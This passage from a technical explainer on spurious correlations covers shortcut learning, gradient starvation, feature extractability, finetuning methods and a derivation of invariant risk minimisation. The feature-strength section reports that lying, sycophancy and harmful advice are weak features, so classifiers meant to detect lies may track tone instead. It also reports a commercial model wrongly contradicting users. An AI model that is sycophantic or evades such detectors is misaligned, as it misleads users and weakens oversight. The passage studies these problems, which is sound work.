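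To isolate the effect of statistical skew in a real network, Nagarajan and colleagues had to remove geometric skew. They took 30,000 digit images and made two copies of each, adding a colour-like channel that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. These 60,000 images formed the control set. For the skewed set, they duplicated agreeing images until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to fit, so the max-margin classifier is the same for both sets. A fully connected network trained on the skewed set was still less robust to changes in the extra channel than one trained on the control set. A ResNet trained on photographs with a coloured line gave the same result, but the control network was not completely robust either, which suggests a further cause in deep networks.

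Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that linear models do not rely on colour in tasks of this kind when neither skew is present.

### The phases of training when shape is an XOR

Shape in real images is not a linear feature, and a network has to learn its own detectors for it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed this harder case throughout training. Their input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal, so neither number predicts the label by itself. The third number equals the label except in a minority share q of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. The XOR represents shape, and the third number represents colour.

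The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. SGD trains both layers with the logistic loss and draws a fresh batch of examples at every step. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases.

Phase Ia lasts only a few steps. Each neuron has a weight on the colour input and an output weight. At the start, the two weights may have opposite signs, in which case the neuron's response to colour pushes the prediction the wrong way. By the end of the phase, the signs agree in every neuron.

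In phase Ib, the colour weights grow exponentially. The shape weights grow similarly, since all the margins are still small and nothing is suppressing them. But a neuron receives a direct push towards colour from the beginning, because colour predicts the label by itself, and the push towards the XOR is about √d times smaller. By the end of this phase, the network predicts the label from colour alone.

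Phase II takes up most of the training. Colour now gives the majority examples large positive margins and the minority examples equally large negative ones. The majority's gradients shrink, which slows the growth of the colour weights. The shape weights slow much more, because their growth rate is multiplied by a factor that falls exponentially as the colour margin rises. This is gradient starvation in a network that learns its own features, whereas Pezeshki and colleagues had to assume that the features stay nearly fixed.

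The main theorem is that, as d grows, accuracy on the majority group tends to 1 and accuracy on the minority group tends to 0. This holds after roughly ln(d)/η training steps, which would be enough for the same kind of network to learn the XOR if the colour were uninformative.

The theorem assumes small initial weights, a wide enough hidden layer, and batches much larger than d. Its most restrictive condition is that the minority share q must shrink faster than 1/ln(d), so that minority examples become vanishingly rare as the input gets larger. Only the analysis of phase II needs this last condition. The network also learns colour first when the minority share is fixed, for example at 5%, but training then proceeds differently.

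### What a fixed minority share changes

Minority examples have negative margins while the network follows colour, so their factor σ(−m) is close to 1. They pull against colour and in favour of shape. With a fixed share of them, the colour margin stops growing where the two groups' pulls on the colour weights balance, at

m = ln((1 − q)/q).

This is the log-odds of colour being right, which appeared in the Colored MNIST calculation. For q = 5%, it is 2.94.

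At this margin, the factor is 1 − q for a majority example and q for a minority example. The average over both groups is (1 − q) × q + q × (1 − q) = 2q(1 − q), compared with ½ when training began. The gradient for shape is therefore 4q(1 − q) times what it would be if colour were uninformative. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the factor 4q(1 − q) for a network in which one part has already learned colour and the rest has learned nothing.

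LaBonte and Muthukumar then used a simplified model of a single neuron to estimate how long shape takes to overtake colour. The last column below is calculated from their formula with an initial shape weight of 0.001.

| Minority share | Margin where colour stops growing | Gradient for shape, relative to no colour correlation | Time for shape to overtake colour, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
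| 10% | 2.20 | 36% | 1 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 19% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 4% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.4% | 31 |

The times are only indicative, since nobody has yet proved how a full network behaves at a fixed minority share. But LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 inputs agree with the general picture. When the minority was large enough, the colour weights grew, overshot and then shrank, and several neurons began to learn the XOR around step 500. The network eventually reached perfect accuracy on both groups.

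Qiu and colleagues had already measured the slowdown in larger experiments. They used parity functions, which extend XOR to more inputs. The label depended on ten inputs and the spurious feature on four others. The model learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger, and even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference until the spurious feature matched the label about 80% of the time, after which training time rose steeply. The formula fits this only loosely, since at 80% the gradient for the core feature is still 64% of normal. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it also becomes much harder for gradient descent to repurpose neurons that have already learned the spurious feature.

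A network can also learn the core and spurious features at the same time, as Qiu and colleagues found in a second set of tasks. These tasks used "staircase" functions, which a network learns in stages, with each stage making the next one easier. This is a problem for remedies that stop training early and treat the examples the network gets wrong at that point as the minority group. On these tasks, the examples such methods selected overlapped poorly with the true minority.

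### Separate neurons, and a colour feature that stays

When a network learns both features, it mostly learns them in different neurons. Qiu and colleagues tracked the weights of individual neurons on the parity and staircase tasks. Almost all the neurons that had specialised in the spurious inputs stayed specialised in them, while other neurons gradually developed large weights on the core inputs. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division in their simulations.

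It is harder to tell what each neuron responds to in an image network, so Qiu and colleagues fitted two new last layers to the same trained network, one to predict the core feature and one to predict the spurious feature. Very few neurons had large weights in both. Last-layer retraining uses this separation by reducing the weights on the neurons that carry the spurious feature.

Those neurons do not disappear once the network has learned shape. When the correlation was strong, a new last layer could still recover the spurious feature after long training, even with regularisation. At a weak correlation, where the spurious feature was right about 60% of the time, that feature faded as the network learned the core feature.

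The loss function gives a reason for colour to persist. Suppose shape contributes a margin of s to every example, while colour adds c to the majority's margin and subtracts c from the minority's. Qiu and colleagues write the average loss as

(1 − q) × ln(1 + e^(−(s + c))) + q × ln(1 + e^(−(s − c))).

For q = 5%, the value of c that minimises this is 2.94 when shape contributes nothing and 1.51 when s is 4. As s grows, the best c approaches 1.47 but never falls below it. This is half the original log-odds and also the limit of the colour weight in the four-corner data. At q = 40% the limit is only 0.20, which fits the observed fading.

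With s = 4 and c = 1.51, minority examples have a margin of about 2.5, so the network classifies them correctly. Good accuracy on the minority group therefore does not show that a network has stopped using colour. If shape contributes a margin of only 1 on new images because they are blurred or unusual, colour will determine the answer again.

### Whether the network learns shape in the end

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that minority accuracy tends to 0. This seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that their networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious feature predicted the correct label 99% of the time.

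The difference comes from the correlation and the length of training. In the theorem, the minority share goes to zero as the input grows, so almost no examples remain to pull the network away from colour. The theorem also describes the network only after a set number of steps, so it does not rule out that the network learns the XOR later. Qiu and colleagues held the minority share fixed and trained for much longer. With a 1% minority share, the gradient for shape is 4% of normal, and enough steps can make up for that.

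Both also assume an unlimited supply of new examples, which finetuning does not have. A network that sees the same few minority images repeatedly can memorise them, which makes their margins positive even though the network has not learned shape. The training signal that encourages it to learn shape then shrinks with the rest of the signal. This probably happened to the Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained. It had fitted almost every training image in the minority groups, so longer training had little left to correct. When Qiu and colleagues limited the size of their datasets, a simpler spurious feature also made the final result worse, as well as slowing learning.

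The geometric skew makes this outcome more likely, because memorising a small minority takes little weight. Showing the network extra copies of the minority images would correct the statistical skew but not the geometric skew, since fitting an image twice needs no more weight than fitting it once. Only new minority images increase the weight needed to memorise the minority.

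## What changes when a pretrained model is finetuned

Most of the networks in the last two sections started from random parameters, so they had to learn to detect both colour and shape. A pretrained model can usually detect both already. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that pretrained image representations contain spurious features, and that removing them improves the worst-group accuracy of linear classifiers. Finetuning therefore has fewer features to build, and its result depends mainly on which existing features it connects to the label.

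### Extractability

A finetuned model can fail to use a feature that it represents well. After researchers finetuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to classify whether one sentence implies another, it classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. In the finetuning data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were labelled "implies". Yet a classifier trained on BERT's internal representation can recover who did what to whom with more than 90% accuracy.

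Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that two quantities explain such cases. The first is each feature's *extractability*, or how available it is in the pretrained model. They measured this in bits, using much the same method that Marty and colleagues later used for description length, so a low figure means that the feature is easy to extract. The second is the evidence against the spurious feature, which is the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature without the core feature.

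The first test used a small network trained from scratch to classify sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. A match between the first and last numbers took about a thousand times as many bits to extract as the spurious feature. When this match was the core feature, the network kept relying on the 2 even with a large share of counterexamples in the training data.

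Lovering and colleagues finetuned pretrained language models on 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one, the core feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was an opening word such as "often". For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that gave almost perfect results. The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the core feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, the models used it without any counterexamples.

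Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, because they did not change a feature's extractability and observe the effect. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same tendency when finetuning uses rewards instead of labelled examples.

In image models, pretraining can also replace one shortcut with another. *ModelDiff* (2022) compares networks trained on Waterbirds with and without ImageNet pretraining. Adding a small yellow square to a test image raised the predicted probability of "landbird" by 12% in networks trained from scratch, but lowered it in pretrained ones. Adding a human face to the background raised that probability by up to 4% in pretrained networks and made no significant difference in the others. A likely reason is that ImageNet pretraining produces features that respond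 to faces, while training on the small bird dataset alone would not.

### Scoring the strength of a feature

A study from August 2026 tested many more pairs of features and gave each feature a single score. It covered 37 features of text, such as its language, whether it contains code, and whether it contains lies. To compare language and code, the researchers finetuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to answer X for Spanish code and Y for English prose. The prompt mentioned two categories without describing them. Both features predicted the label perfectly, so the model could have used either. When the researchers then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language.

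The experiment covered 663 pairs of features, each tested in both directions (for example, also with English code against Spanish prose), which made 1,326 contests. Another language model wrote most of the passages, and a third checked that each passage had the intended properties. Both classes covered the same topics.

The result of a contest between features A and B is a margin. It is the log-odds that the model gives to A's answer over B's, averaged over the two kinds of test passage. The researchers found that they could give each feature a strength s such that

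margin of A over B ≈ s_A − s_B.

The strength scores work like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. For example, if language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 5, the expected margin would be 3, or odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the answer that language indicates. To test the scores, the researchers left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths and predicted the missing result. For finetuned models, the researchers predicted the winner in 92.4% of cases.

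Language was among the strongest features, along with leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained to detect lies will therefore probably detect tone instead if the lies in its training data also share a tone. In one test, a model trained on data where tone and lying coincided was given an unemotional passage about tides in which every sentence was false. It still classified the passage by tone, with a margin of 5.6 (odds of about 270 to 1). When the researchers finetuned a model with 27 billion parameters, all the safety-related features became stronger, but only harmful advice gained much.

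### Finetuning compared with a linear probe

The researchers also trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers on the internal activations of an unchanged model, on the same data. The probes' choices were even more regular than the finetuned models' choices, but much harder to influence.

| | Finetuned model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly from strengths | 92.4% | 96.5% |
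| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Average gain in margin from making the losing feature more intense | 3.7 | 0.22 |
| Effect of naming the intended feature in the prompt | Usually moves towards it | Almost none |

A short calculation explains why the probe behaves so regularly. Suppose that feature A shifts the average activations of a passage by a when it is present and by −a when it is absent, and that B does the same with b. The two training classes then lie at a + b and −(a + b) around a common centre, so the probe measures how far a passage lies in the direction a + b. A test passage with A but without B lies at a − b, and its score is

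(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe therefore tracks whichever feature changes the activations more, and |a|² is that feature's strength. This is only approximate in a real model, because features do not combine by simple addition.

Finetuning also changes how the model processes the text, which this calculation describes less well. Shifts in the average activations over the passage had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the finetuning strengths, compared with 0.85 for shifts at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Some marks that appear only once in a passage, such as a random string of characters, influenced finetuned models far more than their effect on the average activations would suggest.

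Naming the intended feature in the prompt was often enough to change what a finetuned model learned. For example, the prompt could ask the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. This made the model rely more on the named feature in the large majority of comparisons between two features, including most of those where it had favoured the other one. With the larger model, this worked even when the named feature was lying. The method takes almost no effort to try, but it can only be used with models that take written instructions.

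The researchers found that adding counterexamples helped both kinds of classifier, and that the benefit depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the data. The results of Lovering and colleagues do not contradict this, because number and share rose together in their experiments. Adding one complete extra group, such as English code labelled as code, led the model to classify the remaining group correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the difference in strength exceeded about 12.7.

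A single score per feature does not fully predict which feature a model learns, because the result also depends on how the features are combined. The finetuned model learned mood when one class contained confident, happy passages and the other hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the classes were confident and sad versus hedged and happy. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of finetuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage.

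The researchers rate their work slightly below the standard of an interim research update. AI systems wrote and ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers put the chance that the overall account is right at about 80%, but think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. They are most concerned about the artificially generated passages. The ranking is probably more reliable than any single number, since finetuning four other language models gave similar rankings, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.92.

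### Supervised finetuning, DPO and KTO

Developers finetune language models in several ways, and the choice of method could affect how strongly a model picks up a spurious feature. In *supervised finetuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce good answers word by word. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question to train the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) needs only single answers marked as good or bad.

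*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods on Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its nine training sets covered mathematics, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints. In some sets, the good answers contained an irrelevant element, such as a date, that the bad answers lacked. In others, the good answers covered an unusually narrow range, such as only the numbers 1 to 5. Either 10% or 90% of the examples in a set had the spurious pattern.

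The best method depended on the task. DPO and KTO were more accurate than SFT in mathematics, both when 10% of the examples were spurious and when 90% were. SFT did better on most of the document questions, often scoring about 0.40 to 0.48 against 0.30 to 0.34 for the other two. All three methods had very low accuracy on two of the three instruction tasks. Raising the share of spurious examples from 10% to 90% often reduced accuracy, most clearly where the spurious answer was always "no answer". In some mathematics tasks, accuracy stayed level or rose slightly.

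These results are weak grounds for choosing a method. Shuieh and colleagues did not train any models on data without the spurious pattern, so a method that scores higher at both levels may just be better at the task. The feature-strength study measured reliance on each feature more directly. In that study, SFT and DPO both made models rely more on the same feature when the two features differed clearly in strength.

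Spurious correlations of this kind also reach commercial models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 13. They attribute such errors to training data assembled from separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, in which a question's style happens to correlate with a type of answer. In an automated search for prompts that made Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradict the user, 52% of the final prompts succeeded. This is not the error rate in ordinary use, because the search keeps the prompts that work best. In Tülu 3, a model with public training data, Murray and colleagues traced many failures that had survived a later stage of reinforcement learning to patterns in the supervised finetuning data.

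### How finetuning distorts pretrained features

Full finetuning adjusts every parameter, so it can damage good features learned in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens. Finetuning normally starts by adding a new last layer, the *head*, with random or zero weights. The head and the features then change together, but the features change only for the kinds of input in the finetuning data.

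Suppose the correct output is x + z, and the pretrained model computes the feature 0.5x + 0.5z, which is correct except for its scale. In the finetuning data, z is always zero. If training changes only the head, the head learns to multiply the feature by 2, and the prediction x + z is correct for all inputs. If training also changes the feature, and the head starts at zero, the feature's weight on x grows from 0.5 to about 1.06 and the head rises to about 0.94, so their product is 1. The feature's weight on z receives no gradient and stays at 0.5. The final prediction is about x + 0.47z, which fits the training data perfectly but gives z less than half its correct weight.

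Kumar and colleagues compared three procedures on ten distribution shifts, including photographs against sketches and satellite images from different continents.

| Method | Average accuracy on familiar data | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Training only the head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Training the head, then full finetuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training the head first works because the head is already close to its final value when full finetuning begins, so the features change less. On one dataset they moved about 20 times less than in ordinary finetuning. Stopping training early did not have the same effect. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point, full finetuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training only the head.

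The advantage of training only the head depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With a weaker pretrained model, full finetuning scored higher on shifted data than training only the head, by 71% to 66% on one task. Full finetuning also did better when the new data closely resembled the old.

Feature distortion is a different problem from a colour shortcut. It affects inputs unlike anything in the finetuning data, whereas a test set with reversed colours contains the same colours and shapes in different proportions. Training the head first doesn't prevent a colour shortcut if the head learns to use colour.

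### Where in the network the shortcut sits

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) investigated which layers are responsible for a shortcut. They divided each network into six blocks of layers, then trained some blocks on images with a spurious feature and the others on the same images with that feature made uninformative. They then measured errors on unbiased test images. They used four image networks pretrained on ImageNet and three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, and photographs watermarked with a handwritten digit.

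The shortcuts caused many errors despite the pretraining. When almost all the training birds had the matching background, a finetuned ResNet-18 misclassified 18.2% of unbiased test images, compared with 2.1% after training on unbiased data. ConvNeXt-T, a more modern network, misclassified 10.9%, compared with 0.8%.

Tsoy and Konstantinov split this increase into *encoding* and *forgetting*. Encoding measures how much training the earlier blocks on biased data leads the later ones to rely on the spurious feature. Forgetting measures the errors that remain when the earlier blocks have learned from biased data but the later ones learn from unbiased data. Encoding happened before the last layer, and forgetting happened mostly in that layer. No single block accounted for either.

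Different spurious features were encoded in different blocks of the network. In DeiT-Ti, a vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the watermark's encoding. In CelebA, where the spurious feature is gender, the fifth of the six blocks accounted for about 60% in all four networks. Describing the encoding as "early" is therefore more accurate for a simple mark than for a complex property of a face.

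Between 67% and 88% of the forgetting occurred in the last layer when the bias was strong. "Forgetting" is slightly misleading, because most of the information about the core feature was still present just before that layer. Training only the last layer on unbiased data would therefore remove 67–88% of the extra errors. For the ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, that would reduce the error rate from 18.2% to roughly 7%. The remaining gap of about five percentage points comes from damage in the earlier layers, which a new last layer cannot repair.

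In the opposite combination, the last layer was trained on biased data and all the earlier blocks on unbiased data. This caused almost no extra errors on the watermarked photographs and Waterbirds. But those blocks had learned the task itself without the bias, unlike the blocks of an ordinary pretrained model. Because the pattern differed between datasets and networks, Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend choosing separately for each case which layers to freeze or train more slowly.

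### What pretraining protects against

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, give a rule of thumb: pretraining helps with inputs unlike the finetuning data, but not with biases within that data. They proved a version of this for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss. If the loss has a minimum, gradient descent ends at

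final weights = weights fixed by the data + the part of the initial weights perpendicular to all the training inputs.

Pretraining determines the initial weights, so it can affect only the second term.

Pretraining can determine whether a finetuned model follows colour or shape when the two always agree in the finetuning data. An image can be described by two numbers, one for shape and one for colour, each +1 or −1. If the numbers are always equal, every input lies on one line, and training never changes the weight on the difference between them. The initial weights then determine which feature the model follows when shape and colour disagree. This case resembles the contests in the feature-strength study and the datasets without counterexamples in the work of Lovering and colleagues.

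If the data include images in which shape and colour indicate different labels, no direction perpendicular to the data is left, so the data determine both of a linear classifier's weights. On Colored MNIST, the classifier would end with a weight of 1.10 on shape and 1.73 on colour, whatever its initial weights. Real networks are not linear, and finetuning often stops well before convergence, so pretraining can still have some influence.

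Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on ImageNet photographs by adding a colour tint that was correlated with the label in training but not at test. They finetuned two pretrained vision transformers, including CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. They compared each with a network trained from scratch that had the same accuracy on the training distribution. The pretrained models had almost no advantage at test, however strong the correlation and even when the head was trained first. They had a substantial advantage when the tint appeared only in the test images.

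Comparing models at equal accuracy is important because a pretrained model may make fewer errors on the minority group simply by being better at the task overall, which this measure does not count as robustness. Pretraining can also help directly if the model has already learned the distinction that the label requires. This probably explains why the pretrained network that Lim and colleagues finetuned on cats and dogs relied more on the animal than on its colour.

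Pretraining makes it practical to finetune on a much smaller dataset, which is easier to clear of bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues finetuned a pretrained model to recognise hair colour from 64 carefully selected images in which hair colour was not correlated with gender. This model was more robust than one finetuned on the whole of CelebA.

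## The invariant risk minimisation objective, step by step

Finetuning on a small unbiased dataset, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did with 64 images, requires someone to know which feature is spurious and choose images in which it does not predict the label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead requires training data divided into environments in which the spurious correlation has different strengths, and the person training the model does not have to know which feature is spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues developed IRM from an older statistical method for finding causes.

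### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proposed the older method, invariant causal prediction, in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It assumes that a variable keeps the same relation to its direct causes when conditions change, as long as the change does not affect the mechanism that produces the variable. The variable's relation to other variables, including its own effects, may change.

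They illustrate this with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more when experimenters had disabled other genes than when they had not. Among samples with the same activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, which makes YPL273W a candidate cause of YMR321C's activity.

The full procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the input variables, test whether the target's relation to that subset is the same in all environments.
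2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report only the variables that all the remaining subsets share.

If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5% of the time, the reported variables are all causes with probability at least 95%. This is because the true set of causes passes its test with at least that probability, and when it does, any variable that appears in every passing subset must be a cause. The method often reports few causes or none. With data from only one environment, even the empty subset passes, so the method reports nothing.

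Patel (2026) showed in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, when the environments differ enough, the invariant subsets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the target and none of its effects. These subsets can also contain irrelevant variables, so invariance alone does not single out the direct causes, which form the smallest invariant subset. This matters little for prediction, because an irrelevant variable, such as the temperature when a photograph was taken, adds only a little random error.

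Invariant causal prediction is hard to apply to images. The number of subsets to test doubles with every added variable, and an image has thousands of pixels. More fundamentally, no subset of pixels contains the shape without the colour. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out that selecting variables cannot separate causes from effects when every observed variable mixes the two. A method for images therefore has to learn its own features.

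### A linear example

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the problem with three numbers, X₁, Y and X₂. The task is to predict Y from the other two.

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. Colored MNIST has the same structure, with shape as X₁ and colour as X₂.

One training environment has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. The table shows the least-squares regression weights for each environment and the resulting average squared error.

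| Variables used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

The weights in the last row follow from treating X₁ and X₂ as two noisy measurements of Y. The best combination weights each measurement by the inverse of its noise variance, which gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights depend on the environment. Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in every environment, and it has by far the largest training error.

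ERM on the pooled data gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16. If σ² falls to 0.01 in a new environment, the squared error of this predictor is about 0.88, compared with 0.01 for the predictor based on X₁. An environment could also break the link between Y and X₂ completely, for example by fixing X₂ at a million, and the ERM predictor would then output values around 937,500.

Arjovsky and colleagues show that several other methods fail on this example. Minimising error in the worst environment instead of average error amounts to changing how much each environment counts in the average, so the model still gives X₂ a large weight. Another method selects features that have the same distribution in every environment, which rules out X₁ because its variance changes. Invariant causal prediction also rejects X₁, because it requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution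 in every environment, and here the noise in Y varies.

The example also shows that the environments must differ in more than the spread of X₁. Lu and colleagues give each of the three noise terms its own variance, and the weights in the joint regression depend on the noise in Y and X₂ but not on the noise in X₁. If two environments differed only in the spread of X₁, the joint regression would have the same weights in both, and comparing them would not reveal that X₂ is spurious.

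### What makes a predictor invariant

IRM treats a network as two parts. The *representation* Φ turns an input into features, and the *classifier* w turns the features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is w(Φ(x)). R^e is the average loss, or risk, in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues say that Φ gives an *invariant predictor* if a single classifier w achieves the lowest risk possible with Φ's features in every environment.

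For the squared error and the cross-entropy loss, the best classifier outputs the average label of all inputs with the same features. The definition therefore requires that average to be the same in every environment, at least for features that occur in all of them. We can check this for the coloured digits from the recipe used to generate them.

| What the representation keeps | Example | Chance of label 1, first environment | Chance of label 1, second environment |
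|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | a 7 | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | a red digit | 80% | 90% |
| Shape and colour | a red 7 | 92% | 96% |
| Shape and colour | a green 7 | 43% | 25% |
| Nothing | any digit | 50% | 50% |

Only a representation that keeps the shape and drops the colour, or one that keeps nothing, passes the test.

The condition concerns only the average label, not the spread around it. As Patel points out, this makes it weaker than the condition in invariant causal prediction. The weaker condition helps in the linear example because the average of Y for a given X₁ is X₁ in both environments, however noisy Y is. IRM therefore accepts the regression on X₁, which invariant causal prediction rejects.

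### The two-level problem

IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ R^e(w∘Φ),

subject to: w minimises R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

Here w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. The total risk in the first line rules out representations that discard all information, because they predict badly. The constraint in the second line also rules out representations that rely on colour. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, sums up the principle in *Against All Likelihood* as "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations."

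The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own optimisation problem. To check one candidate representation, we would have to train the best classifier for it in every environment, and gradient descent on a network goes through many thousands of candidates.

A cleverer search is unlikely to remove the difficulty. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved that, even for linear models with two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial subset of variables has the same regression weights in both. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Practical methods have to approximate or make extra assumptions.

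### From the constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty, which gradient descent can handle:

Σₑ [R^e(w∘Φ) + λ × D(w, Φ, e)].

D measures how far w is from being the best classifier for environment e. The number λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

The squared distance between w and wₑ, the best classifier for the environment, is an obvious choice for D, but it behaves badly as a penalty. With a linear classifier and squared error, wₑ has an exact formula, so no inner training is necessary. To see the problem in the linear example, let the representation keep X₁ unchanged and multiply X₂ by a number c, so that c = 0 removes the spurious variable, and let w = (1, 0), which uses only X₁.

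When c is small but not zero, the best classifier can undo the shrinking by giving the second feature a very large weight, which is 10/(11c) for σ² = 10. The distance therefore grows without bound as c approaches zero, the value at which the representation is correct.

| c | Squared distance to the best classifier | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
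| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance falls as c increases away from its correct value, so gradient descent on the distance would move c in the wrong direction. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the distance approaches zero as c grows, but with this w it levels off at (10/11)², or about 0.83.

The last column of the table shows the alternative they chose. The formula for wₑ comes from the *normal equations*, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], where E is the average over the environment. Solving them for w involves inverting a matrix, and the inversion produces the huge weights. Arjovsky and colleagues skip this step and measure how badly w violates the equations:

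D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

In the example, this equals 100c², a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0. In general, it is zero exactly when w is a best linear classifier for the environment.

### Why the classifier can be the number 1

The new penalty can shrink without the predictor becoming any more invariant. If the network halves all its features and doubles the classifier's weights, its predictions stay the same but the penalty falls to a quarter of its value. Training could repeat this until the penalty is close to zero.

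Fixing the classifier in advance closes the loophole. This does not restrict the predictions, because the representation can compensate for any invertible change to the classifier. The simplest option is to let Φ output a single number, the prediction itself, and fix w at 1. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, a 2025 paper on extending IRM, explains that if a representation Φ with a non-zero multiplier w solves the problem, then so does the representation w × Φ with a multiplier of 1.

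A classifier that multiplies by 1 does nothing to the prediction, but the constraint still has content. It now requires 1 to be the best multiplier in every environment, so that no environment could lower its loss by scaling all the outputs up or down. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a weight vector v meets the original constraint, for some linear representation and linear classifier, exactly when

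v · ∇R^e(v) = 0 in every environment,

where ∇R^e(v) is the gradient of the risk with respect to the weights. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* for nonlinear representations: a linear classifier on many features admits the same predictors as a single multiplier.

In the linear example, this condition is enough to find the answer by hand. With weight a on X₁ and weight b on X₂, it becomes

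σ² × (a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

This has to hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket must be zero, so b² must also be zero. This leaves a² = a, so a is either 0 or 1. The only candidates are therefore the predictor that always outputs zero and the one that uses X₁ with a weight of 1. The zero predictor has squared errors of 20 and 40, twice those of the other, so minimising the risk term selects the predictor that uses X₁. Two environments are enough in this case, but Kamath and colleagues showed that on some other tasks, predictors that are not truly invariant also pass the test with a single multiplier.

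### IRMv1 and its gradient penalty

The normal equations apply only to the squared error, but the derivative of the risk with respect to the multiplier gives the same measure for other losses. This leads to the version that people train in practice, IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [R^e(Φ) + λ × (dR^e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

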